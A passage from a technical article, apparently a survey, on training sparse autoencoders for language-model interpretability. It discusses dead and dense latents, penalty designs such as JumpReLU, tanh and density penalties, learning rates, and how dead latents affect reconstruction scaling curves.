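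Anthropic's February 2024 notes in the Transformer Circuits Thread explain why the rare latents in Neel Nanda's replication all had the same encoder direction. Subtracting the shared bias gave some input coordinates a nearly constant value. Whenever the sparsity penalty lowered a latent's output, training reduced its encoder bias and changed its weights on those coordinates, which then acted as a second negative bias. These weights changed in the same way for every suppressed latent, so the latents ended up with the same encoder direction.

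| Recipe | Penalty | Warm-up of λ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | L1, weighted by decoder length | first 5% of training | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | L0 | 10,000 steps (0.5% of training) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | tanh | all of training | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| McDougall and colleagues | squared distance from a target L0 | 50,000 steps | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
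| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ReLU on synthetic data | L1 | first third of training | – |

*Warm-up schedules and learning rates. Anthropic's learning rates are defaults that it adjusts from run to run.*

The warm-ups range from 0.5% of training to all of it. No published comparison seems to isolate their effect on dead latents.

### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe lets the decoder columns take any length and multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its column. The gradient on that length is

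$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lVert v_i \rVert} = z_i\,(\lambda - 2\, r \cdot \hat{v}_i),$$

where *v̂<sub>i</sub>* is the column's direction and *r* is the reconstruction error. Training can therefore reduce a latent's contribution by shortening its column, which doesn't stop it from firing. When the column has a fixed length, training can only lower the pre-activation, and that may silence the latent. This could explain why the weighted penalty leaves fewer latents dead, although Anthropic adopted it to reduce the loss.

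Anthropic considered this change the most important since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The older setup often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in wide dictionaries, whereas the new one scaled to several million latents "without issues". However, dead latents were common again in the wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Gated autoencoders provide a more direct comparison. With the original L1 penalty, many of their latents stayed dead despite resampling. With the weighted penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues no longer needed resampling, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar. But they also let the decoder's column lengths vary, initialized them at 0.1, and let the Gated design's auxiliary loss train the decoder. Any of these changes could have contributed.

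### Why a JumpReLU threshold can get stuck

As explained earlier, the gradient on a JumpReLU threshold compares λ with *I<sub>i</sub>*, the error that a firing at the threshold removes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this gradient from a batch of *N* tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_t)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{h_i(x_t)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The function *K* is one when its argument lies between −½ and ½, and zero elsewhere, so a token affects the threshold only if its pre-activation is within half the bandwidth (ε/2) of it. Both the bandwidth and the initial threshold are 0.001.

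This band is narrow. The activations have a mean squared length of 1, so on Gemma 2 9B an untrained latent's pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.017. At first, roughly 100 of the 4,096 tokens in a batch fall in the band. If the threshold rises to four standard deviations and the pre-activations remain Gaussian, this drops to about one token every 30 batches. A latent that has learned a real concept will have more large pre-activations than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

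A latent whose pre-activations all lie below the band around its threshold gets no gradient. The penalty alone should not push a latent far below the band, since the threshold stops rising about half a bandwidth above the latent's largest pre-activation. Encoder updates pose a greater risk because, at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, a typical Adam step can move a pre-activation by up to about 0.004, which is four times the bandwidth. One update can therefore take a latent from firing to well below the band.

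A wider band would reach more latents but make the gradient estimate less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths and found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the designers suspected that any single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. Larger batches and momentum, which should make the estimate less noisy, had not helped much.

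Few latents died in their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, so whether latents die also depends on the rest of the training setup. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes the original method as slow, with L0 barely responding to λ during the first billion tokens. But this is one practitioner's experience, and the SAEBench JumpReLU dictionaries reached an L0 of about 20 within 500 million tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the L0 penalty for dictionaries on the Qwen3 language models.

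### The tanh penalty and the pre-act loss

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 keeps the JumpReLU but replaces the L0 penalty with a tanh and adds the pre-act loss described earlier, written here as *L<sub>P</sub>*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,z_i\lVert v_i\rVert_2\big) + L_P .$$

With *c* = 4, the penalty is 0.76λ<sub>S</sub> for a firing that contributes a vector of length 0.25, and almost exactly λ<sub>S</sub> for any firing whose vector has length 1 or more. It therefore acts like L1 on weak firings, pushing them towards zero, and like a count on strong ones, which it does not shrink. So it should be about as permissive of strong dense latents as an L0 penalty is.

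An earlier Anthropic experiment with a tanh penalty improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error but made the latents significantly less interpretable. The January 2025 recipe came without interpretability results, so it's unclear whether it avoids this problem.

The recipe also uses a much wider band, with a bandwidth of 2. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents on activations with 2,304 dimensions, the initial weights give pre-activations a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Nearly every token can therefore move every threshold at the start. (Read literally, the recipe sets the logarithm of each threshold to 0.1, which makes the threshold about 1.1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 0.1 as the threshold itself in their synthetic benchmark, which might explain why they got better results after raising it.)

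The pre-act loss gives a gradient to the encoder of a silent latent, however far the latent's pre-activation is below its threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also uses the pre-activation *h<sub>i</sub>* in this loss, which supports the earlier correction to Anthropic's published formula.

Anthropic does not report what share of latents die under this recipe, though it considers the initial encoder biases important for avoiding dead latents. Other groups' measurements vary widely. About 5% of latents were dead in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first synthetic runs, compared with 41.2% in Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder, which had no biases.

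The tanh penalty may not be essential. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU autoencoders on synthetic data with the original procedure, but set both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1. They saw few dead latents, even without warming up the penalty. A wide bandwidth may therefore account for some of the recipe's success.

### Penalizing dense latents directly

The threshold gradient can be estimated for any penalty that depends on how often latents fire. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this to add a term for the square of each latent's density. With *p<sub>i</sub>* for the density within a batch, the penalty has the form

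$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the density at which the second term equals it. Training now moves each latent's threshold to the point where its weakest firings reduce the error by λ(1 + 2*p<sub>i</sub>*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) instead of λ. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, this is 11λ for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, but only 1.02λ for one that fires on 0.1%.

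Penalizing only the square of each latent's density would be simpler, but it would barely penalize rare latents. At a fixed L0, minimizing this penalty would also minimize the variance of the densities, so the histogram would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones. This might help prevent dead latents, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The combined penalty removed most dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. The JumpReLU paper had raised the concern that removing dense latents might reduce JumpReLU's accuracy to about that of Gated autoencoders.

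McDougall and colleagues used a stronger version when they trained Gemma Scope 2, adding a separate penalty on dense latents. No residual-stream latent fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They don't report how much this penalty alone affects reconstruction.

When Smith and colleagues weighted interpretability scores by density, the new penalty generally scored better than the L0 penalty, though Gated autoencoders did best at low L0. Unexpectedly, the new dictionaries' scores rose with L0 beyond a certain point, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

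They also worry that the penalty merely splits a dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. Such a split lowers the penalty. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of tokens and training replaces it with five latents that each fire on a different fifth of those tokens. L0 and the reconstruction stay the same, but with *p*<sub>0</sub> at 10% the penalty falls from 2.0λ to 0.72λ.

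The histogram is only weak evidence against such splitting. Dense latents make up at most 78 of the 131,072 latents in comparable dictionaries, so splitting each into ten equal parts would add at most about 700 latents, or 0.5% of the dictionary. The parts would have densities between 1% and 10%. Gated autoencoders may already split dense latents. At an L0 of about 70, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated autoencoders had a group of latents with densities between 1% and 10%, whereas JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders instead had a group of denser latents.

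If a dense latent tracks something real, such as position in a text, splitting it divides one continuous quantity into several ranges. The dictionary keeps the information, but no single latent represents it. If the penalty instead suppresses the latent without replacing it, the dictionary loses the information on a large share of tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace is the same for different starting points, so researchers could measure how well a penalized dictionary still reconstructs the part of the activation in that subspace. A large loss there would show that the penalty removes information, while a small loss would point to splitting.

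### Choosing *k*

A low *k* reduces dense latents but also gives each latent fewer firings to learn from. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that it also causes latents to incorrectly mix features that tend to occur together, because mixing can lower reconstruction error when *k* is smaller than the number of features present.

In one example, two perpendicular features of equal strength occur together on 40% of inputs, and the first occurs alone on another 40%. Only one latent may fire on each input. One latent stays aligned with the second feature. If the other represents the first feature exactly, the mean squared error is 0.4. Tilting it about 32 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.15, so training favours the tilted latent.

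In a test on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. Features that tend to exclude each other also mix, with negative signs.

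This makes the usual way of comparing penalties, plotting reconstruction error against L0, less reliable. When L0 is too low, the dictionary with the lower error may be the less accurate one. The slightly higher reconstruction error under the density penalty is therefore not strong evidence against it.

The right L0 for a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it using the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, since mixed latents overlap more. In their dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a known concept, also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

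An L0 of 200 is about 9% of Gemma-2-2B's dimension, well below the roughly 30% at which TopK dictionaries become dense. But an L0 this high conflicts with earlier advice from Anthropic researchers to train sparser dictionaries. Both can be right, because a higher *k* may improve the typical latent while adding a few poor ones.

An L0 of 750 appeared to be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0.

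The similarity measure's minimum can be very broad, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust it more to rule out a low L0 than to find the best one. Dead latents could also distort the measure. If their decoder columns still point in random directions, they lower the average similarity regardless of how similar the live latents are, so it would be safer to leave them out.

### Lowering *k* during training

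Llama Scope's TopK autoencoders started with a larger *k*, which He and colleagues reduced early in training so that latents would begin firing sooner. Starting high also helped in the synthetic experiments, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 linearly over the first 25,000 of 30,000 steps, ending at the correct value of 11. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but many latents remained wrong when it started at 2. The mixed latents learned at low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training cannot easily leave.

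If *k* starts too high, latents can die as it falls, and Active Subspace Initialization stops working if L0 stays near half the model dimension for long. These results favour starting moderately above the final *k* and lowering it slowly. The successful synthetic run started with *k* at less than twice its final value, so it doesn't show that a much larger reduction would be safe.

### Learning rates

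Norton's controlled runs provide the best evidence that a high learning rate kills latents. Tripling the normal rate from 0.001 to 0.003 sharply raised the share of dead latents. Even 0.001 is five to twenty times the rates in the table above, and at those lower rates we would expect single updates to silence fewer latents.

Warming up the learning rate could prevent latents from dying early in training. In Norton's experiments on the mean offset, most deaths had happened by step 50. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the rate over 1,000 steps from a tenth of its final value, so it is still only slightly above a tenth at step 50. No published test seems to compare dead latents with and without this warm-up.

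Rajamanoharan and colleagues also turned off Adam's momentum, after finding slightly better reconstruction with less of it. Large updates are still a danger when a latent fires again after a long inactive period. Without momentum, the first update can be up to about thirty times the learning rate, whereas momentum spreads a similar total movement over many steps.

The case for lowering the learning rate at the end of training rests mostly on practical experience. Both Anthropic recipes lower it linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps, but neither reports dead rates with and without the decay. Smaller steps should cause fewer late deaths, but they also slow the recovery of latents that are already dead. The synthetic runs in *Sparse but Wrong* used neither warm-up nor decay and still recovered the true features when L0 was correct.

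### What to change as the dictionary widens

The learning rate probably has to fall as dictionaries grow wider. Gao and colleagues found the best rates for small dictionaries and extrapolated the trend to larger ones. The largest rate at which their training converged fell as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of latents. McDougall and colleagues used the same rate from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, a range over which that rule would lower it eightfold. The rule comes from TopK dictionaries, so it may not apply to their JumpReLU dictionaries. If it does, their widest dictionaries should have the most latents that die because the update steps are too large.

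L0 can change even when the L1 coefficient is fixed. Anthropic found cases where halving the width and doubling the training length changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Comparing widths at the same sparsity therefore requires adjusting the coefficient for each width or training towards a target L0.

An L0 target creates a different problem in wide dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the penalty is (2λ/*L*\*)(L0 − *L*\*)², where *L*\* is the target, so each extra active latent adds about 4λ(L0/*L*\* − 1) to it. The initial thresholds are so low that roughly half of all latents should fire at the start. With a target of 10, this increase is initially about 3,000λ per latent at a width of 16,384 and 200,000λ at a width of one million. L0 may therefore fall much faster in the wider dictionary, and Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents die when it falls too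 quickly. The gradual warm-up of λ reduces this risk, but a wider dictionary may need a longer warm-up.

The pre-act loss also becomes stronger relative to the reconstruction loss as the dictionary widens, because rarer latents get less gradient from reconstruction. Anthropic notes that the pre-act loss should have a smaller weight than the other terms, by a factor of the typical density. At a fixed L0, this density falls as 1/*n*, so the weight should too. Keeping the default of 3 × 10⁻⁶ while widening a dictionary from 32,768 to a million latents would make the pre-act loss 32 times stronger relative to the reconstruction loss.

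The best *k* probably rises with width, because a wider dictionary can represent more of the features present on each token. In the synthetic data with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a dictionary of 25 latents worked best at an L0 near 7.6, and one of 50 latents at 11. Doubling the width raised the best L0 by only about 45%, so the mean density fell by more than a quarter. The size of the increase depends on how common the additional features are, which nobody knows for a language model.

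## What dead and dense latents do to scaling curves

A scaling curve shows how reconstruction error falls as a dictionary widens. Researchers use these curves to choose a width and compare activation functions. They usually plot error against nominal width, which includes dead latents, so the curve looks flatter if the dead fraction grows with width. Dense latents can also distort the curve, because they take up places in the code that rarer latents could use.

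### Error against width and against compute

Most published curves follow a power law, in which error is proportional to *n*<sup>−*b*</sup> and plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponents are small. With *b* = 0.16, doubling the width lowers the error by about 10%, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 76 times as wide.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves of error against width and error against compute for TopK autoencoders. For the width curve, they trained every dictionary until its error had nearly stopped improving, within a small tolerance. For the compute curve, they took the lowest error any dictionary reached with a given amount of compute, whether or not it had converged. They call the compute curve "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because the goal of training is to obtain the latents, not the reconstructions, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower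 error more easily. In practice, they would choose a training length between those used for the two curves.

The main scaling study of ReLU autoencoders is *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (2024), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of a four-layer model, varying the number of latents and training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Their loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. This loss can fall because the latents' outputs shrink, even if reconstruction doesn't improve, so the exponent of its scaling curve isn't comparable with one for error at fixed L0. They kept the learning rate fixed, and note that tuning it together with width and training length might change the trends.

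### A joint law for width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues also fitted a single formula to converged GPT-4 dictionaries of different widths *n* and sparsity levels *k*. With their coefficients, the normalized error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and faster when more latents are active. Its exponent is 0.14 at *k* = 20, 0.16 at *k* = 32 and 0.22 at *k* = 128. The second term, called the irreducible error, doesn't depend on width. At *k* = 32 it is 0.20, or a fifth of the error from always predicting the mean activation.

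The irreducible term makes up a larger share of the error as the dictionary grows wider. At *k* = 32, the formula gives a total error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents, about half of it irreducible. Extrapolated to 16 million latents, the total is 0.30, two thirds of it irreducible. A power law with no irreducible term, fitted to the total error near each width, would have an exponent of 0.085 at 131,072 latents and 0.054 at 16 million, although the formula's exponent is 0.16 at both. The exponents from such fits therefore depend on the range of widths tested.

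Gao and colleagues included an irreducible term because their fits were substantially worse without it. They had not expected one, since a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly. Dead latents are one possible reason for a scaling curve to flatten.

### How dead latents lower the exponent

Dead latents add nothing to a reconstruction, so suppose that the error depends only on the number of live ones, with exponent *b*. Suppose also that the alive count grows as width to the power *a*, the exponent calculated earlier for the SAEBench dictionaries. Then

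$$L \propto n_{\text{alive}}^{-b}, \qquad n_{\text{alive}} \propto n^{a} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \propto n^{-ab}.$$

If the number of live latents grows as nominal width to the power *a*, a curve with exponent *b* in live latents has exponent *ab* when plotted against nominal width. For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, *a* was 0.70, so an exponent of 0.16 in live latents would appear as 0.11.

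The dead fraction affects the slope only if it changes with width. If the same fraction δ is dead at every width, *a* is 1 and the error at every width is multiplied by (1 − δ)<sup>−*b*</sup>. With *b* = 0.16, the error rises by about 5% if a quarter of the latents are dead and about 18% if 65% are. The 7% dead latents in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 would raise its error by only about 1%.

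If the number of live latents stops growing, the error stops falling. A fit with an irreducible term would then include the remaining error in that term, even though more live latents would reduce it. A short measuring window misses more live latents in wider dictionaries, which makes *a* too low, and dividing the measured exponent by *a* then overstates *b*.

### Nominal and live width on Pythia

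Yin and colleagues measured both the error and the fraction of latents that were alive in the SAEBench dictionaries for Pythia-160m at three widths, which allows a direct test. The table uses the dictionaries with an L0 of about 20.

| Width | JumpReLU: live latents | JumpReLU: error | TopK: live latents | TopK: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,500 | 3.34 | 4,100 | 3.11 |
| 16,384 | 6,700 | 2.95 | 16,200 | 2.63 |
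| 65,536 | 14,400 | 2.69 | 59,200 | 2.35 |

*Squared error multiplied by 100, on Pythia-160m at an L0 of 19 (JumpReLU) and 20 (TopK). Live latents calculated from the alive fractions.*

TopK improves faster than JumpReLU as nominal width grows, with an exponent of 0.101 compared with 0.078. When only alive latents are counted, JumpReLU improves faster, with an exponent of 0.125 compared with 0.105 for TopK. The next table repeats the calculation for other dictionaries.

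| Subject model | Nominal L0 | By width: JumpReLU | By width: TopK | By alive count: JumpReLU | By alive count: TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 20 | 0.078 | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-160m | 40 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-160m | 80 | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.119 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.122 | 0.099 |

*Exponents from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, calculated from the measurements of Yin and colleagues.*

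At an L0 of 40 on Pythia, counting only alive latents removes most of the gap between the designs without reversing it. At an L0 of 80, it removes about two thirds of the gap.

The reversal at an L0 of 20 arises because the two exponents cover different ranges, not because JumpReLU makes better use of its live latents. Both curves flatten as the number of live latents grows, and the TopK curve extends to four times as many. From 4,100 to 16,200 live latents, TopK's exponent is 0.122, almost the same as JumpReLU's over a similar range.

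On Pythia, a JumpReLU dictionary reconstructs about as well as a TopK dictionary with the same number of live latents. At JumpReLU's three counts of live latents, the TopK curve gives errors of 3.30, 2.93 and 2.67. These are about 1% below the JumpReLU errors, and JumpReLU's slightly lower L0 is enough to explain the difference. The same comparison at nominal L0 values of 40 and 80, adjusted for the actual L0, matches every JumpReLU error to within 2%.

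Dead latents also account for much of the apparent floor in the JumpReLU curve. A power law plus a constant of about 2.2 fits the three JumpReLU errors at an L0 of 20 exactly. When the same formula counts only alive latents, the constant falls to about 1.1, though rounding in the published errors allows anything from zero to 1.6. TopK has few dead latents, and its constant hardly changes, from 1.96 to 1.88, so its flattening must have another cause. Three points are too few to establish that a floor exists.

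Dead latents don't explain every difference between designs. On GPT-2 small at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found a steeper scaling curve for TopK than for ReLU, although both had about equally few dead latents. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty is part of the reason. When they refitted the latents' outputs while keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, the ReLU errors fell noticeably, though a gap with TopK remained.

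### Why the alive count is not a causal correction

The alive count describes the dictionary that training produced, but we can't infer from it how much lower the error would be if the dead latents had stayed alive. Dividing the measured exponent by *a* assumes that they would have been as useful as the latents added by a wider dictionary with no dead latents. Some may have died because there was little error left for them to reduce.

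Gemma-2-2B is a counterexample. At 65,536 latents and a nominal L0 of 20, the JumpReLU dictionary has an error of 2.10 with 51% of its latents alive, and the TopK dictionary has an error of 2.12 with 87% alive. TopK has 1.7 times as many live latents, which at an exponent of 0.1 should make its error about 5% lower than JumpReLU's, but its error is slightly higher.

The two dictionaries differ in sparsity. Yin and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned copy of the JumpReLU dictionary to the original's sparsity, and that copy has an L0 of 22. Judging by how TopK's error changes with *k*, TopK's error would fall to about 2.07 at an L0 of 22. TopK would then be ahead by 1.5%, still much less than expected from its extra live latents.

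Yin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, described earlier for ReLU dictionaries, offers a closer look at cause and effect, because it changes the alive count of a dictionary that already exists. They also fine-tuned JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries:

- In a JumpReLU dictionary of 4,096 latents on Pythia with an L0 of 38, the alive fraction rose from 76% to 97%, but the error stayed at 2.62. At the exponents above, it should have fallen by about 3%.
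- In a similar dictionary with an L0 of 155, they kept the adjustable activation function fixed at its initial shape, which closely copies JumpReLU. The alive fraction rose from 81% to 99.9%, and the error fell only from 1.34 to 1.33.
- In the TopK dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 20, the alive fraction fell from 90% to 71%, but the error rose only from 2.35 to 2.36.

The number of live latents can therefore change by a fifth or more with almost no effect on error. The revived latents were trained only briefly, since the extra training was about 4% of the original run. In the third case, general improvements from fine-tuning may have hidden part of the loss. Even so, these results are evidence against treating all live latents as equally valuable.

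Some dead latents may be discarded duplicates. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that some Gemma Scope dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead on more than 250 million tokens. Michaud et al. suggest that two latents may have moved too close together, and training then silenced one to reduce L0. Reviving the duplicate would raise the alive count without improving the reconstruction. However, there are far too few of these pairs to explain a dead fraction of tens of percent.

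On Pythia, by contrast, extra live latents clearly could have helped JumpReLU at an L0 of 20. The TopK dictionary with 59,200 live latents has an error of 2.35, while JumpReLU, with 14,400, has an error of 2.69 on the same activations. How much dead latents raise the error therefore depends on the subject model and on L0, so no fixed correction will be right across models and L0 values.

### What dead latents cost in compute

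Dead latents also shift the compute curve. At a fixed number of training tokens, computation grows in proportion to nominal width, because the encoder has to compute a pre-activation for every latent to determine which ones fire. Gao and colleagues wrote routines that skip inactive latents in the decoder and in most of the gradient calculations. These routines can reduce total computation up to sixfold, but the encoder's forward pass remains, so dead latents still require a lot of computation.

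The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. It therefore takes about 2.8 times as much computation per token as a dictionary of 12 million latents, all live. The same total computation could have trained the narrower dictionary on about 2.8 times as many tokens.

How much this raises the error depends on the exponent of the compute curve. O'Neill and colleagues, whose dictionaries for text embeddings had no dead latents, measured compute exponents between 0.11 and 0.16. With those exponents, wasting a factor of 2.8 in compute raises the error by 12% to 18%. This is only a rough guide for a language model.

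A rising dead fraction also makes the compute curve shallower. If the number of tokens needed to converge grows as *n*<sup>0.6</sup>, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, total compute grows as *n*<sup>1.6</sup>. The error then falls as compute to the power −*ab*/1.6. For *b* = 0.16, the magnitude of this exponent is 0.10 if the live latents keep pace with width (*a* = 1) and 0.07 if *a* = 0.70.

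The best-for-compute curve is partly protected from the effect of dead latents. If many latents die at some width, a narrower dictionary trained for longer will reach a lower error with the same compute and replace the wider one on the curve. The recommended width is then too low for anyone whose training method keeps latents alive.

Autoencoders trained for a compute curve may also have more dead latents than those trained to convergence. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the compute curve is about four times the best rate for convergence. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate of a run set up for the compute curve reduced the number of dead latents.

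### Slots lost to dense latents

A dense latent takes up part of the budget of active latents at every width. Judging by their densities, the four dense latents that recur in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries together account for 1.25 of the active latents per token on average, or 4% of the budget when *k* is 32.

This has little effect on the scaling curve. If those slots contributed nothing, the rest of the dictionary would behave as if *k* were 30.75. In the joint formula for GPT-4, that change raises the error at 131,072 latents by 0.7% and lowers the width exponent from 0.163 to 0.161. The actual effect should be smaller, since the dense latents do reconstruct something.

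The curves bend much more when L0 is high enough to allow dense solutions that resemble principal component analysis. The joint formula predicts that extra width helps more as *k* rises, but Gao and colleagues apply it only to small *k* because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the model dimension. The TopK dictionaries for Pythia show where the prediction fails.

| L0 | Share of model dimension | Exponent by width | Exponent by alive count | Exponent from the GPT-4 formula |
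|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| 40 | 5% | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.104 |
| 80 | 10% | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 160 | 21% | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| 320 | 42% | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.148 |
| 640 | 83% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.162 |

*TopK on Pythia-160m from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, calculated from the measurements of Yin and colleagues. The last column applies the formula of Gao and colleagues, including its irreducible term, to the same widths.*

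Up to an L0 of 80, the Pythia exponents are close to those from a formula fitted to a far larger model. At an L0 of 320 or 640, width has almost no effect, which is similar to the result on GPT-2 small at *k* = 512.

At high L0, dead latents are mostly a result of the flat scaling curve, not its cause. Counting only live latents doesn't restore the slope, because a few dense ones already reconstruct nearly everything. At an L0 near 640, Yin and colleagues' widest fine-tuned ReLU dictionary has fourteen times as many live latents as the TopK dictionary of the same width, but its error is only slightly lower (0.14 versus 0.16).

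### Undertraining

Training every dictionary on the same number of tokens flattens a scaling curve even if no latents die. If the number of tokens needed to converge grows with width as *n*<sup>0.6</sup>, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about 5.3 times as many tokens. The SAEBench dictionaries all saw roughly 500 million tokens, so the widest are probably the furthest from convergence. This could explain some of the flattening in TopK, whose exponent, measured against the number of alive latents, drops from 0.122 for the first quadrupling of width to 0.087 for the second.

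The effects of undertraining and dead latents are hard to separate, because dead latents need time to recover. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, dictionary width had no measurable effect on the error of the sparsest autoencoders. The researchers suspect that the dead latents in these autoencoders never revived. If so, longer training could lower the error both by reviving latents and by improving those already alive. Recording the number of live latents and the error throughout training would help separate the two effects.

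Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding their unconverged 16-million-latent dictionary from their fit. Few latents in the dictionaries they included were dead at the end of training. Undertraining and dead latents are therefore unlikely to account for most of the irreducible term in their joint formula.

### Noise in the activations

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure. As an extreme case, they trained TopK autoencoders with *k* = 32 on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension.

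A mixture of structured and random components produces a curve that bends. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 latents halves the error if the exponent is 0.26, but lowers it by only 10% if the exponent is 0.04. As the structured part shrinks, the random part makes up more of the remaining error, and it is hard to distinguish from a constant over any practical range of widths. The "irreducible" error might therefore fall very slowly.

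This explanation fits the TopK results better than one based on dead latents, because it doesn't require any latents to be dead. But Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the irreducible term, and they haven't measured how much of a real activation behaves like noise.

### Latents that share one curved feature

Wider dictionaries can also use additional live latents for features they already represent. Michaud and colleagues study feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously in several dimensions, such as a set of points on a circle. ReLU autoencoders can cover the circle with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc, and each added latent lowers the loss a little.

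Their model treats training as dividing *N* latents among features. Feature *i* is present on a share of inputs proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and giving it *n<sub>i</sub>* latents lowers its loss to *n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−β</sup>. The best division gives each feature a number of latents proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is its frequency. Two outcomes are possible:

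| Condition | Loss falls as | Features found grow as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | *N*<sup>−α</sup> | *N* |
| β < α | *N*<sup>−β</sup> | *N*<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup> |

When β is below α, dividing common manifolds more finely lowers the loss more than learning rare features does. In one simulation, most of the dictionary's 100 million latents went to a single manifold, and only 3 million features were learned. All of those latents would count as alive, so counting live latents would not reveal the problem.

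It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. When they also let the distance from the centre vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder had learned a basis for the space, so extra latents would be free to find other features. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the pessimistic case.

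Estimates of α are even less certain. Michaud and colleagues ranked Gemma Scope latents by firing frequency and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74, and they suggest from this that α is 0.5 to 0.7. But under their definition the exponent is −(1 + α), so the measured exponents would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. The frequencies of latents in a finite dictionary therefore can't be used to determine which case applies.

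If finely divided spheres with a β of 0.05 dominated the loss, the scaling curves would have exponents near 0.05. Most measured exponents are between about 0.1 and 0.26 at low L0, so this kind of division doesn't seem to dominate at the widths researchers have tested. It could matter more in wider dictionaries.

### Differences between layers

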